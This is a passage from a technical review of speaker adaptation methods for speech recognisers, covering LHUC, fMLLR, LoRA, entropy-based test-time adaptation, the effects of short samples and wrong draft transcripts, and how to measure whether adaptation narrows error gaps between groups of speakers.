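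Swietojanski and colleagues used networks with six layers of 2,048 units, which gives 12,288 scales per speaker. A full matrix mixing the outputs of just one such layer would have about 4.2 million entries. According to *Lattice-Based Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Klejch, Fainberg and colleagues, 2019), even adapting a single inserted layer tends to overfit, or fit the particular sample too closely, including mistakes in the draft. LHUC overfits less because it adapts only the diagonal of the matrix.

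Across four collections with 270 test speakers, Swietojanski and colleagues measured relative error reductions of 5% to 23% with LHUC. On one set of 28 TED talks, many by non-native speakers, LHUC lowered WER from 22.1% to 19.1%. Adding it to fMLLR lowered WER from 20.8% to 18.4%. LHUC also worked better with little speech. On another set of talks with a WER of 15.0% before adaptation, ten seconds of speech per speaker lowered WER by at least half a point with LHUC, while fMLLR raised it to 16.1%. LHUC had far more parameters to estimate, so the number of parameters alone does not determine how much speech a method needs. One difference is that LHUC starts from a network that already works on unadapted speech. The fMLLR network was trained on transformed features, so a bad transform gave it input unlike its training data.

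The draft's quality had a limited effect. In a related experiment that the paper cites, the draft came from a Gaussian system whose WER was 8.1 points higher than the neural network's. LHUC still lowered the network's WER, but only by one point.

A broadcaster could also store a presenter's scales and reuse them in every programme without a second pass, though it would have none for a one-time guest. On recorded meetings, LHUC reduced WER from 27.1% to 25.3% when the system estimated the scales from the meeting it was transcribing, and to 25.4% when it took them from another meeting with the same speaker.

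LHUC can only reweight patterns that the network has already learned. Swietojanski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network trained on a mixture of two curves. It learned their average, and no rescaling of its units could reproduce either curve well. A recogniser trained on few speakers of some accent might similarly lack the units needed to represent it. To address this, Swietojanski and colleagues use a form of speaker adaptive training, which trains the network jointly with a set of scales for each training speaker. On the 28 TED talks, this lowered the adapted WER further, from 19.1% to 18.0%. The network also learns one general set of scales for unknown voices, so the same model can produce the draft, whereas the equivalent method for Gaussian systems needed two models.

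### Retraining without moving too far

The most flexible option is to continue training the network itself on the speaker's recordings, which is called fine-tuning. It can change the patterns that units respond to, but a large network can also memorise a few minutes of speech, along with any errors in the transcript. One remedy is a penalty for giving different outputs from the original model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the training objective becomes

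L = (1 − ρ)·L_CE + ρ·KL(f ‖ f_s)

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, f and f_s are the outputs of the original and the adapted network, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this sum is equivalent to ordinary training with a softened target for each frame:

(1 − ρ)·P̂(y | x) + ρ·f(y | x)

P̂ is the label from the transcript. Suppose the draft transcript assigns a frame to "p", perhaps because the language model gave a higher score to a word with that sound, while the original network gave "p" a probability of 0.3 and "b" 0.7. With ρ = 0.5, the target becomes 0.65 for "p" and 0.35 for "b". A wrong label then does less damage, but the network also learns less from a correct one. The penalty is a disadvantage for a speaker whom the original model fits badly, because it holds the adapted model close to a poor starting point.

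Bell and colleagues put the average relative error reduction at 14.8% with the penalty and 8.7% without it. These averages come from different sets of experiments, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. In an early test on telephone conversations, the gain was only 3%.

A simpler way to limit the change is to retrain only a few layers. Meng and colleagues retrained the lowest two layers of a seven-layer network, using draft transcripts of four speakers recorded in noisy places, and WER fell from 17.84% to 16.25%. As an alternative to adaptation, they trained a second network so that its lower layers gave a separate classifier as little information as possible about who was speaking. Its WER was 16.95% without adaptation and 15.46% with it. Adaptation helped this network almost as much in relative terms (8.8%, against 8.9% for the ordinary one), even though its training was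 meant to remove differences between speakers.

### Low-rank updates

Fine-tuning also creates a storage problem, since every speaker needs a copy of all the weights that changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + B·A

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,024 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,024, so together they contain 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many as W. The correction can change the layer's behaviour in only 16 independent directions. B normally starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

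An earlier form of this idea exists in speaker adaptation. Bell and colleagues describe a method that builds a speaker's transform by adding a diagonal matrix to the product of two thin matrices. If the product has rank zero, only the diagonal matrix remains, and the method is the same as LHUC.

In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) applied LoRA with rank 16 to two matrices in each of Whisper's attention layers, which determine how the model combines information from different parts of the recording. They trained on roughly 13 to 17 minutes of correctly transcribed speech per voice. LoRA can also learn from draft transcripts, but it normally uses the ordinary training loss, so it is prone to the same errors as other fine-tuning.

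A low rank can be too restrictive when a voice is very unusual. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), rank-8 LoRA performed 15% to 39% worse, in relative terms, than full fine-tuning on the same amount of data, possibly because such a small correction could not account for the differences between the speech and Whisper's training data.

### Adapting to one utterance by reducing uncertainty

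Test-time adaptation needs neither a transcript nor a speaker label. It takes the recogniser's own uncertainty as the signal to improve. A recogniser that outputs letters gives each frame i a probability P_ij for each letter j, and the average entropy over L frames measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −(1/L) · Σ_i Σ_j P_ij · log P_ij

A frame with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two letters has an entropy of 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. The method changes the weights to reduce the entropy, H, on the assumption that a model suited to the recording would be more certain. But entropy doesn't depend on which letter is correct. It is also 0.33 at 0.1 and 0.9, so reducing it can make the model more certain of a mistake.

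Lin, Li and Lee (2022), in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, introduced the approach to speech recognition under the name SUTA. For each utterance, SUTA performs these steps:

1. It runs the recogniser and divides its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which makes them less extreme. Without this, frames with near-certain predictions have almost no influence, and the least reliable frames steer the update.
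2. It computes the entropy, leaving out frames where the most probable output is "no letter". It adds a second loss that penalises pairs of letters for sharing probability in the same frames.
3. It takes a gradient step on the layers that process the raw sound and on the normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift values inside the network. All other weights stay fixed.
4. After ten such steps, it transcribes the utterance and restores the original weights.

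The ten steps took about 0.12 seconds per second of speech on a single graphics card. The recogniser had been trained on audiobooks. On noisy recordings, SUTA reduced its WER from 31.2% to 25.0%, while training on the model's own best guess, as in two-pass adaptation, reduced it only to 30.4%. Without the division by 2.5, SUTA reduced it only to 29.9%. With the division, SUTA also lowered WER on audiobooks, from 8.6% to 7.3%. The relative reduction in WER was about 12% for utterances under two seconds and 17.5% for longer ones.

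Whisper requires a different calculation because it produces a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. Earlier methods for such models took the single most likely transcript and reduced the entropy at each step along it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, showed that this leaves out half of the gradient:

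∇H = E[Ĥ(y)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability of transcript y, Ĥ(y) is the sum of the entropies at each step of y, and E is the average over the transcripts the model might produce. The older methods use only the last term, which makes each step more certain. The other term makes transcripts with high uncertainty less likely, and estimating it requires several candidate transcripts.

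Huang and colleagues generated 16 candidates for each of ten gradient steps and updated only the normalisation parameters of a small Whisper model. On English read by people with six first languages, the average WER fell from 19.35% to 18.77% with the older method and to 16.21% with the best version of the new one. For Spanish speakers, the older method raised WER from 18.31% to 19.47%, while the new one lowered it to 15.19%. Some of that gain may have come from considering more candidates, since searching over 16 candidates without adaptation gave a WER of 17.03%.

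Other methods replace entropy or avoid gradient steps. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) scores each candidate transcript with a separate model that measures how well the text matches the audio, so adaptation does not rely only on the recogniser's own scores. *E-BATS* (Dong, 2025) adjusts a small prompt using only forward passes through the network, which takes between a sixth and a half of the memory that gradient-based methods need.

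SUTA and the method of Huang and colleagues discard their adaptation after every utterance, so they need no diarization, and adaptation to one speaker cannot carry over to another who talks in a separate utterance. However, a presenter's twentieth minute benefits no more from adaptation than her first. E-BATS keeps a running average across utterances, but if several people take turns, the average will cover all of them.

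### Examples in the prompt

Speech language models, which accept recordings as well as text, can adapt to a speaker without changing their weights. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025) uses Phi-4 Multimodal, a Microsoft model that converts sound into the same kind of vectors it uses for text. The prompt contains up to twelve recordings, each followed by its correct transcript, and then the recording to transcribe. As the model writes each word, it can draw on everything earlier in the prompt, including how this speaker pronounced other words.

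The model can adapt to an individual only if the examples come from that person, so the system needs a speaker label. Examples from other people with the same accent also help, but less. Most of the gain came within the first half-minute of examples. A broadcaster could use draft transcripts instead of correct ones, but the experiment does not show how well that would work.

### Average gains up to 2020

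Bell and colleagues compared many of the older methods in a meta-analysis of 47 studies on 38 datasets. From 356 comparisons between an adapted and an unadapted system, they calculated an average relative error reduction of 9.72%. The averages for particular kinds of adaptation were:

| Kind of adaptation | Average relative error reduction |
|---|---|
| To a speaker or utterance, changing the model | 8.9% |
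| To a speaker, unsupervised, in two passes | 8.2% |
| To a speaker, unsupervised, while transcribing ("online") | 6.5% |
| To a domain, changing the model | 15.5% |
| Any target, supervised | 12.8% |
| Any target, unsupervised | 8.0% |

Domain adaptation adapts a model to pooled data from a group of speakers or a setting. It reduced errors by more than 50% on average for children's and disordered speech. Those experiments mostly adapted a model to a whole group, so the figure does not measure what a single child would gain from adaptation to their own voice. Combining two methods raised the average gain from 8% to 12%.

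These figures are a historical baseline and cannot be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different recordings, models and amounts of speech. The supervised experiments also often had more data. Bell and colleagues chose many of the studies because they introduced a method or had many citations, which may favour successful results. The main limitation for studying under-representation is that the meta-analysis does not report gaps between groups. An average reduction of 8.2% could include larger gains for women than for men, or the reverse.

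The meta-analysis found that the benefit of adaptation did not shrink as training sets grew. Models trained on less than 50 hours of speech gained about as much as models trained on thousands. Bell and colleagues suspect this is because researchers with large training sets also test on more varied speech. But no acoustic model in the analysis was trained on more than about 10,000 hours, a small fraction of what Whisper had.

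### What adaptation still adds to strong pretrained models

Adaptation gains little for voices that a pretrained model already handles well. Katkov and Liotta trained a separate LoRA correction for each voice on four sizes of Whisper. On audiobooks, the corrections changed the average WER by no more than 0.2 points at any size. On European Parliament speeches, they lowered the WER of the second-largest model tested from 11.13% to 10.37%, a relative reduction of 7%.

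The third collection, Common Voice, consists of sentences that volunteers record on their own devices. For Whisper medium, the largest model in the study, adaptation lowered WER by 5.06 points for the tenth of voices with the most errors and by 0.06 points for the fifth with the fewest. The first figure probably overstates the benefit for difficult voices, because the researchers ranked the voices by errors on the same recordings used to measure the gain. Some voices would have ranked as difficult partly by chance, and their error rates would tend to fall after almost any change to the model. The gains may also depend little on adapting to the individual voice, since one correction trained on all the selected voices together often did as well or better.

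Larger models remove part of the mismatch without adaptation. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (2026) measured a WER on pathological voices of 68.8% for the smallest Whisper model and 12.2% for Whisper medium, both unadapted. But adaptation is not always less useful for larger models. Huang and colleagues found that entropy minimisation reduced errors on speech with added noise by about 11% in relative terms for both the smallest and the largest Whisper model they tested.

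Adaptation reduces errors most when even a strong model recognises the speaker poorly. In the dysarthria study, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 128.4% on read speech, and full fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of transcribed recordings reduced this to 15.8%. Few speakers can supply that much transcribed speech, and the gains without it are smaller. *Decoding while Adapting* (2026) adapted Whisper to older speakers during transcription, using prompts built from sound and text. This reduced errors by a relative 3.0% for English words and 4.5% for Cantonese characters, both below the 6.5% average for online speaker adaptation in the 2020 meta-analysis.

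## Why do speakers with little speech gain less?

In the half-hour news programme, the presenter speaks for twelve minutes and the passer-by for six seconds. The same adaptation method will usually help the presenter far more, because six seconds of speech give only a rough estimate of the adjustment, and a few wrong words in the draft transcript can distort it. Many systems also skip adaptation for speakers with less than a minimum amount of speech. Remedies exist for each of these problems, but several work better for ordinary voices than for unusual ones.

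### Too few sounds to estimate a transform

A full fMLLR transform has 1,640 numbers, arranged in 40 rows of 41, with one row for each feature. Ten seconds of speech give about 1,000 frames, which may seem like plenty because every frame helps to determine each row.

However, the frames are far from independent. Neighbouring frames share more than half of their sound, and a vowel that lasts a tenth of a second produces ten frames that are nearly alike. Ten seconds contain roughly 100 phones, so the sample is equivalent to something closer to 100 independent observations than 1,000. As a rough guide, using linear regression to fit k numbers to n independent observations adds about k/n of the noise variance to the average squared error. The noise here is the ordinary variation of a person's sounds around their averages.

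| Speech | Phones (approximate) | Added error, 41 numbers per feature | Added error, shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 60 | 68% | 1.7% |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 41% | 1% |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 12 minutes | 7,200 | 0.6% | 0.01% |

fMLLR is not quite least squares, so these figures are only indicative. But they suggest that a full matrix is a gamble for the passer-by and nearly free for the presenter.

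A short sample also leaves out many sounds. A sample of 100 phones will probably miss some of the 40 or so in English, and each phone varies with its neighbours. Young notes that a dictionary gives "mood" and "cool" the same vowel, although speakers pronounce it very differently in the two words. A shared transform moves the missing sounds too. This works if the speaker shifts all sounds alike, but a matrix fitted to only a few sounds can move the rest almost anywhere.

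This is consistent with the TED experiment, in which fMLLR made recognition worse with ten seconds of speech. Swietojanski and colleagues found that it lowered WER by one to two points with 30 seconds or more.

One remedy is to match the number of parameters to the amount of speech, as MLLR does with its tree of Gaussian classes. For this method, Kaldi's *RegtreeMllrOptions Struct Reference* lists a default minimum of 1,000 frames per transform. The presenter's 72,000 frames could therefore support up to 72 transforms and the correspondent's 12,000 up to 12, but the passer-by's 600 are too few for one. Kaldi also offers smaller versions of fMLLR, including one with a scale and a shift for each feature (80 numbers) and another with only the 40 shifts.

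Basis fMLLR keeps the full matrix but restricts the form it can take:

W_s = W_0 + Σ_b α_b·W_b

W_s is the speaker's transform, which combines the matrix and the shift. The patterns W_b come from the training speakers, so the system only has to estimate the weights α_b. This method recovered most of the lost gain when Ghoshal and colleagues adapted to single telephone utterances.

As with i-vectors, the drawback is that the patterns describe how *training* speakers differ from one another. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2021) state a similar assumption in *A Unified Speaker Adaptation Approach for ASR*. Their recogniser draws on 64 i-vectors sampled from the training speakers, and they assume that some combination of these can approximate any new voice. This assumption is least likely to hold for a group with few voices in the training data. A method meant to help when a person has provided little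 speech can therefore still depend on having plenty of speech from similar people.

### Pulling an uncertain estimate towards the average

MAP adaptation handles scarce data by trusting the speaker's frames only in proportion to their number. If n frames belong to a Gaussian and their average is x̄, the MAP formula for its new mean becomes

μ̂ = μ_0 + [n / (τ + n)]·(x̄ − μ_0)

With τ = 10, five frames move the mean a third of the way from the model's value to the speaker's, and 100 frames move it 91%. If the model's mean for a sound is 10 and the speaker's frames average 12, the adapted mean is 10.67 after five frames and 11.82 after 100. Statisticians call this pull towards a prior value shrinkage.

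Five frames probably come from a single vowel, which may be an untypical one. Suppose that the speaker's vowels scatter with a variance of 4, as in the earlier examples, and that all five frames share the deviation of that one vowel. The table gives the expected squared distance between each estimate and the speaker's true average:

| Speaker's true distance from the model | No adaptation | Average of the five frames | Shrunk estimate (τ = 10) |
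|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Shrinkage nearly halves the error for the first speaker. It also reduces the error for the second speaker, whose voice is twice as far from the model, but relying on the five frames alone would have reduced it further. According to Bell and colleagues, developers usually set τ to a constant by experiment. With a constant that works best on average, the system will tend to adapt too little to people whose voices differ most from the training data.

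The same idea works for neural networks. Bayesian adaptation estimates a probability distribution for each speaker-specific number instead of a single value. The distribution starts narrow and centred on "no change", and the speaker's data move it. Liu, Geng and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested this on single-word recordings from 16 people with dysarthria (*Recent Progress in the CUHK Dysarthric Speech Recognition System*, 2022). They used draft transcripts and varied the amount of adaptation data from one word to 1.4 hours. They compared LHUC, which scales each hidden unit's output, with a method that adds a bias to it. Without adaptation, WER was 28.7%.

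| Adaptation data per speaker | LHUC | Bayesian LHUC | Biases | Bayesian biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (one word) | 51.6% | 44.7% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| 51 seconds | 45.3% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| 8.5 minutes | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| 34 minutes | 27.7% | 27.8% | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| 1.4 hours | 25.9% | 26.6% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

With one word of speech, LHUC nearly doubled the error rate, but with 1.4 hours it gave the best result in the table. Adapting the biases was much safer with little speech but helped less with a lot. Both methods estimate one number per hidden unit, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference. Speaker adaptive training may explain part of the damage from LHUC. Liu and colleagues had trained these networks with a set of scales for every speaker, and such a network may work badly until it has suitable scales for a new speaker.

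The gain from a single word is statistically significant, but much of it could come from the adaptive training itself, since WER with Bayesian biases was 27.5% after three seconds of speech and 27.4% after 1.4 hours. The gain also depended on the network. On a second network, whose structure Liu and colleagues had chosen by automatic search, Bayesian biases estimated from one word raised WER from 28.5% to 29.6%, and they helped only from 51 seconds of speech onward. The training data also included other recordings of all 16 speakers, so a new speaker with dysarthria might need more speech than these figures suggest.

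### When the draft transcript is wrong

In the earlier example, a speaker produced the model's two sounds at 12 and 22 instead of 10 and 20 and needed a shift of −2. Now suppose the sample has 20 frames of each sound, and the draft assigns a quarter of the first sound's frames to the second. Each of these five frames contributes 20 − 12 = +8 instead of −2:

b = [15·(−2) + 5·(+8) + 20·(−2)] / 40 = −0.75

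The speaker's sounds end up at 11.25 and 21.25, so adaptation has removed less than 40% of the mismatch.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the draft also assigned five frames of the second sound to the first, each would contribute 10 − 22 = −12, and the shift would again be −2. Random errors are more likely to balance out in a long sample, which is also less likely to consist entirely of an unusually bad stretch. If errors occur independently at a WER of 25%, at least five of ten words will be wrong about 8% of the time, but an error rate of 50% over a thousand words is practically impossible.

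But an unadapted model's errors are systematic. The boundary between the two sounds is at 15. The speaker's first sound is only three units from it and the second is seven, so in nearly all its errors the model mistakes the first sound for the second. More speech does not help. With 2,000 frames of each sound and the same quarter of the first misrecognized, the shift would still be −0.75.

This problem grows with the mismatch. Suppose the frames scatter around each sound with a variance of 4 and the draft labels each frame as the nearest sound. For the speaker at 12 and 22, about 7% of the first sound's frames get the wrong label, and the estimated shift is −1.67, or 83% of the correct one. For a speaker at 14 and 24, 31% get the wrong label, and the estimate is −2.46, or only 61% of the correct −4. So adaptation corrects a smaller share of the mismatch for a speaker the model already recognises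 poorly.

Real drafts are better than this because the language model and the dictionary rule out many wrong labels. Repeating the process also helps. After the first shift, the speaker at 14 and 24 is 1.54 units from the model, and a second round with new labels leaves a mismatch of about 0.2. However, this works only if the first draft is mostly right. If the model had sounds at every multiple of ten and someone spoke six units above them, most frames would be closest to the wrong sound, and the estimated shift would be about +0.9, in the wrong direction.

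Meng, Li and Gong (2019), in *Adversarial Speaker Adaptation*, measured the effect of transcript quality separately from that of the amount of speech. They adapted a Microsoft recogniser, trained on 2,600 hours of American English, to seven people dictating text messages, using either correct or draft transcripts of 20 to 200 utterances per person. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the adapted model's internal values from the original's, and the adapted model learns to make them indistinguishable. This keeps the adapted model from drifting too far from the original. WER without adaptation was 13.95%.

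| Utterances per speaker | Fine-tuning, correct transcript | Fine-tuning, draft | Adversarial, correct transcript | Adversarial, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.68% | 14.18% | 13.03% | 13.66% |
| 50 | 13.39% | 14.01% | 12.72% | 13.61% |
| 100 | 13.31% | 13.81% | 12.35% | 13.09% |
| 200 | 13.21% | 13.73% | 11.94% | 12.85% |

Fine-tuning on 20 or 50 draft transcripts was worse than no adaptation, though with 20 it added only about 46 errors in a test of about 20,000 words. More speech helped with every method, but it did not reduce the penalty for using drafts. For fine-tuning, that penalty was 0.50 points with 20 utterances and 0.52 with 200. For adversarial training, it rose from 0.63 to 0.91. One would expect this if many of the errors in the drafts are systematic.

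### How much do label errors matter in practice?

Some experiments suggest that errors in the draft matter less than the two-sound example implies. When Swietojanski and colleagues used stronger language models to improve the drafts of TED talks, the WER after LHUC adaptation hardly changed, with anything from ten seconds to several minutes of speech. Adapting with correct transcripts did lower WER substantially, but the recogniser was tested on the same talks, so the network may partly have learned the test transcripts.

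The size of the adjustment seems to matter most. Falavigna and colleagues adapted a network to 1,320 noisy sentences read by four people, treating all the sentences as a single set. They either retrained the whole network or estimated a small transform at its output, with about 13% as many parameters. They also tried leaving out sentences with poor draft transcripts, which they identified using a separate program that predicted each sentence's WER from 41 measurements, such as the recogniser's confidence and how plausible the text was.

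| Sentences used for adaptation | Whole network | Small transform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| All | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| Those with a low predicted WER | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Those with a true WER of at most 10% | 12.4% | 13.0% |

The small transform did better than adapting the whole network when the drafts were unfiltered. Filtering by predicted WER improved the small transform by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the whole network. Adapting the whole network did better only when the researchers selected sentences by their true WER, which a broadcaster cannot know. This supports the view that small transforms tolerate label errors.

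Confidence filtering suits people who talk a lot. In a related test on the same recordings, the best selection kept about 600 of the 1,320 sentences. A presenter with twelve minutes of speech can lose half and still have six, but a passer-by with one badly recognised sentence may have nothing left. Filtering also discards the most speech from the people the model recognises worst. Bell and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to adapt to several possible transcripts at once, so that an error in any one of them matters less and no speech is discarded.

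### Speakers below the minimum

Many systems avoid bad estimates by requiring a minimum amount of speech before adapting. Kaldi's *FmllrOptions Struct Reference* lists a default minimum of 500 frames, or five seconds, for fMLLR. Speakers below the minimum keep the initial transform, which changes nothing. Someone with 4.9 seconds of speech therefore gets no adaptation, while someone with 5.1 seconds gets a full transform. MAP and Bayesian estimates have no such jump because their adjustment grows gradually from zero as the amount of speech increases.

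Passing the threshold does not guarantee a benefit. fMLLR was harmful when it used ten-second samples of TED talks, even though they were twice as long as Kaldi's default minimum. A developer can raise the minimum, as the Cambridge team did with its ten-second rule, but then more speakers get no adaptation.

When a speaker has too little speech for adaptation, the effect on accuracy depends on the model used in the second pass. An ordinary model performs as it did in the first pass, but a model trained on adapted speech may do much worse. In an experiment they call rather unrealistic, Swietojanski and colleagues gave unadapted features to a network trained on fMLLR features, and WER was 26%, compared with 15% for an ordinary network. LHUC then lowered the 26% by more than eight points. The Gaussian system of Anastasakos and colleagues lost almost no accuracy in the same situation, so the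 damage varies greatly between systems. The safe option is to keep the ordinary model's output for any speaker with less than the minimum amount of speech.

Another fallback is to share a transform among similar voices, as in the Cambridge system. This works well for a man with a common accent in a programme full of such men, but not for the only woman in it, because she can only be grouped with men.

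A minimum amount of speech can therefore create a difference between groups even if adaptation works equally well for every voice. Suppose two groups both start with a WER of 20%, and adaptation lowers it to 18% only for speakers above the minimum. If those speakers account for 90% of the words in one group and 50% in the other, the groups' average WERs fall to 18.2% and 19%, a gap of 0.8 points. Whether this happens in real broadcasts depends on who speaks only briefly. In the French study, the gender gap appeared among people who spoke rarely and briefly.

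### How quickly do the gains grow?

With methods that work on short samples, the first seconds of speech help the most. On the eleven TED talks of about ten minutes each, adapting to ten seconds of draft-transcribed speech lowered WER by 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on the version of LHUC. Adapting to the whole talk lowered it by 2.2 to 2.6 points, so around a quarter of the gain came from a sixtieth of the speech. Swietojanski and colleagues found that speaker adaptive training roughly doubled the improvement from LHUC for samples of up to 30 seconds, and that its advantage shrank for longer samples.

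Zhao and colleagues tested adaptation with very small amounts of speech, using an end-to-end model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. They removed the least important 10% of the encoder's weights, then trained only those positions on correctly transcribed sentences from the new speaker. One utterance of 15 seconds reduced errors by up to 6.5% in relative terms, and five utterances totalling 40 seconds reduced them by up to 18.6%. In a test on four speakers, ten utterances reduced errors by up to 20.6%, so most of the improvement came from the first 40 seconds of speech.

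These results are best cases, because they come from whichever stage of training gave the lowest error rate, and a system with only 15 seconds of someone's speech has none left over for finding that stage. With a single utterance, the best results came after about five passes over the data, and the model then began to overfit much faster than it did with ten utterances.

Newer recognisers show a similar pattern. The speech language model that Roll and colleagues tested also gained most from the first half-minute, even though it had no speaker-specific parameters to estimate.

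The more a method can change the model, the longer it keeps improving as adaptation data increases. In the Hong Kong experiment, LHUC was still improving between 34 minutes and 1.1 hours of adaptation data, long after the Bayesian biases had levelled off. The meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues also found larger average gains with more adaptation data. That trend is only approximate because they had to assume the amount of data for some systems, such as ten minutes per speaker for two-pass systems and 30 seconds for embeddings. The studies with more data also tended to use more powerful methods.

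### Linking a speaker across programmes

The most direct remedy for a short sample is to find more speech from the same person. A politician who gives a ten-second answer in each of thirty news programmes has supplied five minutes of speech in all. A system that treats each programme separately makes thirty poor estimates of the politician's voice, or none. If the system recognises the voice across the archive, it can combine the recordings to make one good estimate.

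In the closest test of this, LHUC scales carried over from one meeting to another with almost no loss. The conditions were favourable because everyone wore a headset microphone and Swietojanski and colleagues knew who was speaking. In an archive, the system would have to match each speaker's voice across studio, telephone and street recordings. If it matched voices wrongly, two people would share one transform. Even a correct match might carry over a correction for the wrong microphone.

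Storing voice profiles also raises privacy concerns. Bell and colleagues say one advantage of adapting to single utterances is that the system does not need to keep information about individual speakers. Linking only helps people who appear again. It could give a backbench politician several minutes of adaptation data, but a passer-by who appears once will still have six seconds.

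## What would show that adaptation has closed a gap?

A fall in women's error rate after adaptation does not show that the gap between women and men has narrowed, because men's error rate may have fallen just as much. The test needs four numbers: each group's WER without adaptation, and the WER of the same people on the same recordings with it. If group A starts with the higher WER, the quantity to look at is

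D = (A_without − A_with) − (B_without − B_with)

As long as A's WER stays above B's, a positive D is how many percentage points the gap has shrunk. Lin and colleagues define a similar criterion for background noise, which should raise every group's errors by about the same amount. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. They usually have to assume what would have happened without the treatment, whereas a speech researcher can transcribe the same recording with and without adaptation. Not every study does this. The French broadcast study, for example, has no unadapted system to compare with.

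### Points and percentages

In this example, group A starts at a WER of 30% and group B at 20%:

| Errors removed in A | Errors removed in B | WER of A | WER of B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 20% | 10 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 10% | 28.5% | 18% | 10.5 | 1.58 |
| 8% | 10% | 27.6% | 18% | 9.6 | 1.53 |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 9 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 0 | 1.00 |

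Suppose group A has an error rate of 30% and group B has one of 20%. If adaptation removes 10% of the errors in both groups, the gap falls from 10 points to 9, but A still has three errors for every two in B. Any other change that removed 10% of everyone's errors, such as a better language model, would have the same effect. If A's speakers have less adaptation data and adaptation removes only 5% of their errors, the gap grows to 10.5 points even though both groups improve. To match B's adapted rate of 18%, A would need a 40% reduction, nearly five times the average for unsupervised two-pass adaptation in the 2020 meta-analysis.

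With a reduction of 8% in A, the gap in points shrinks but the ratio grows. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, show that this can happen whenever both groups' rates fall. The difference in infant deaths between Black and White Americans fell from 17.1 per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the excess risk for Black infants rose from 64% to 107%. Moonesinghe and Beckles recommend considering both the difference and the ratio.

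For transcripts, the difference between two groups' word error rates, in percentage points, shows how many more corrections per hundred words one group's speech needs. The ratio of the error rates is a stricter test of compensation, because it falls only if adaptation removes a larger share of the under-represented group's errors than of the other group's. Researchers should choose between the two measures before seeing the results, because groups that change equally in absolute terms will generally not change equally on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportions (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022).

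Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found such a pattern in a real recogniser. They connected Whisper's encoder to a language model and removed some of the encoder's layers to reduce the computation needed. Adapting the language model with LoRA on pooled data lowered WER for every ethnic group. But at every depth of pruning, it raised the ratio of Black speakers' WER, which was the highest, to Asian speakers' WER, which was one of the lowest.

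A gap can also narrow because recognition gets worse for the better-served group. In the same study, removing layers narrowed the gap between age groups only because the oldest speakers, who initially had the highest WER, lost the least accuracy. A successful adaptation method therefore has to lower group A's WER as well as the gap. Average accuracy is no substitute for either measure. In one setting of *InterCorrect* (2026), a method for merging models adapted to different demographic groups, average performance improved while the gaps for age and socioeconomic background grew.

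### Making the groups comparable

Transcribing the same recordings with and without adaptation removes some differences between groups. If group A uses rarer words, it will have more errors both times, and much of that difference cancels in D. A difference does not cancel if it changes how much adaptation helps. In the Cambridge experiment on business programmes, for example, adaptation helped telephone speech far more than studio speech. If all the women had phoned in and all the men had been in the studio, adaptation would have seemed to close a gender gap.

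Topic and speaking style need matching for the same reason. According to Lin and colleagues, women in broadcast collections appear more often in formal, scripted settings, and men in spontaneous conversation. Scripted speech is usually easier to recognise, so it can hide a gap. Its draft transcripts also tend to have fewer errors, which may make adaptation work better.

Each speaker should have the same number of minutes of adaptation data. Katkov and Liotta did something close to this by training on the same number of utterances per voice within each collection and testing on other utterances from the same voice. A run with equal minutes shows whether a method works as well for one group's voices as for the other's. A second run, using however much each person actually said, shows what would happen in a broadcast. If the gap narrows only with equal minutes, the obstacle is speaking time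 rather than the voices.

The test speakers should be absent from the recogniser's training data. If a speaker's voice was in that data, the recogniser will do better on it without adaptation and have less to gain. This could distort a comparison if, for example, the training data include well-known male presenters who also appear in the test. The effect of overlap may be small in other settings. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, reports that models fine-tuned on 13 of the languages kept over 94% of their improvement when no test speaker appeared in training. But those models were adapted to a language, and overlap probably matters more when a model is adapted to a particular voice. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training recordings, so researchers cannot rule out that they include the test speakers.

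A comparison with pooled adaptation is also needed to show whether the gain comes from adapting to the speaker's own voice or just from training on more suitable speech.

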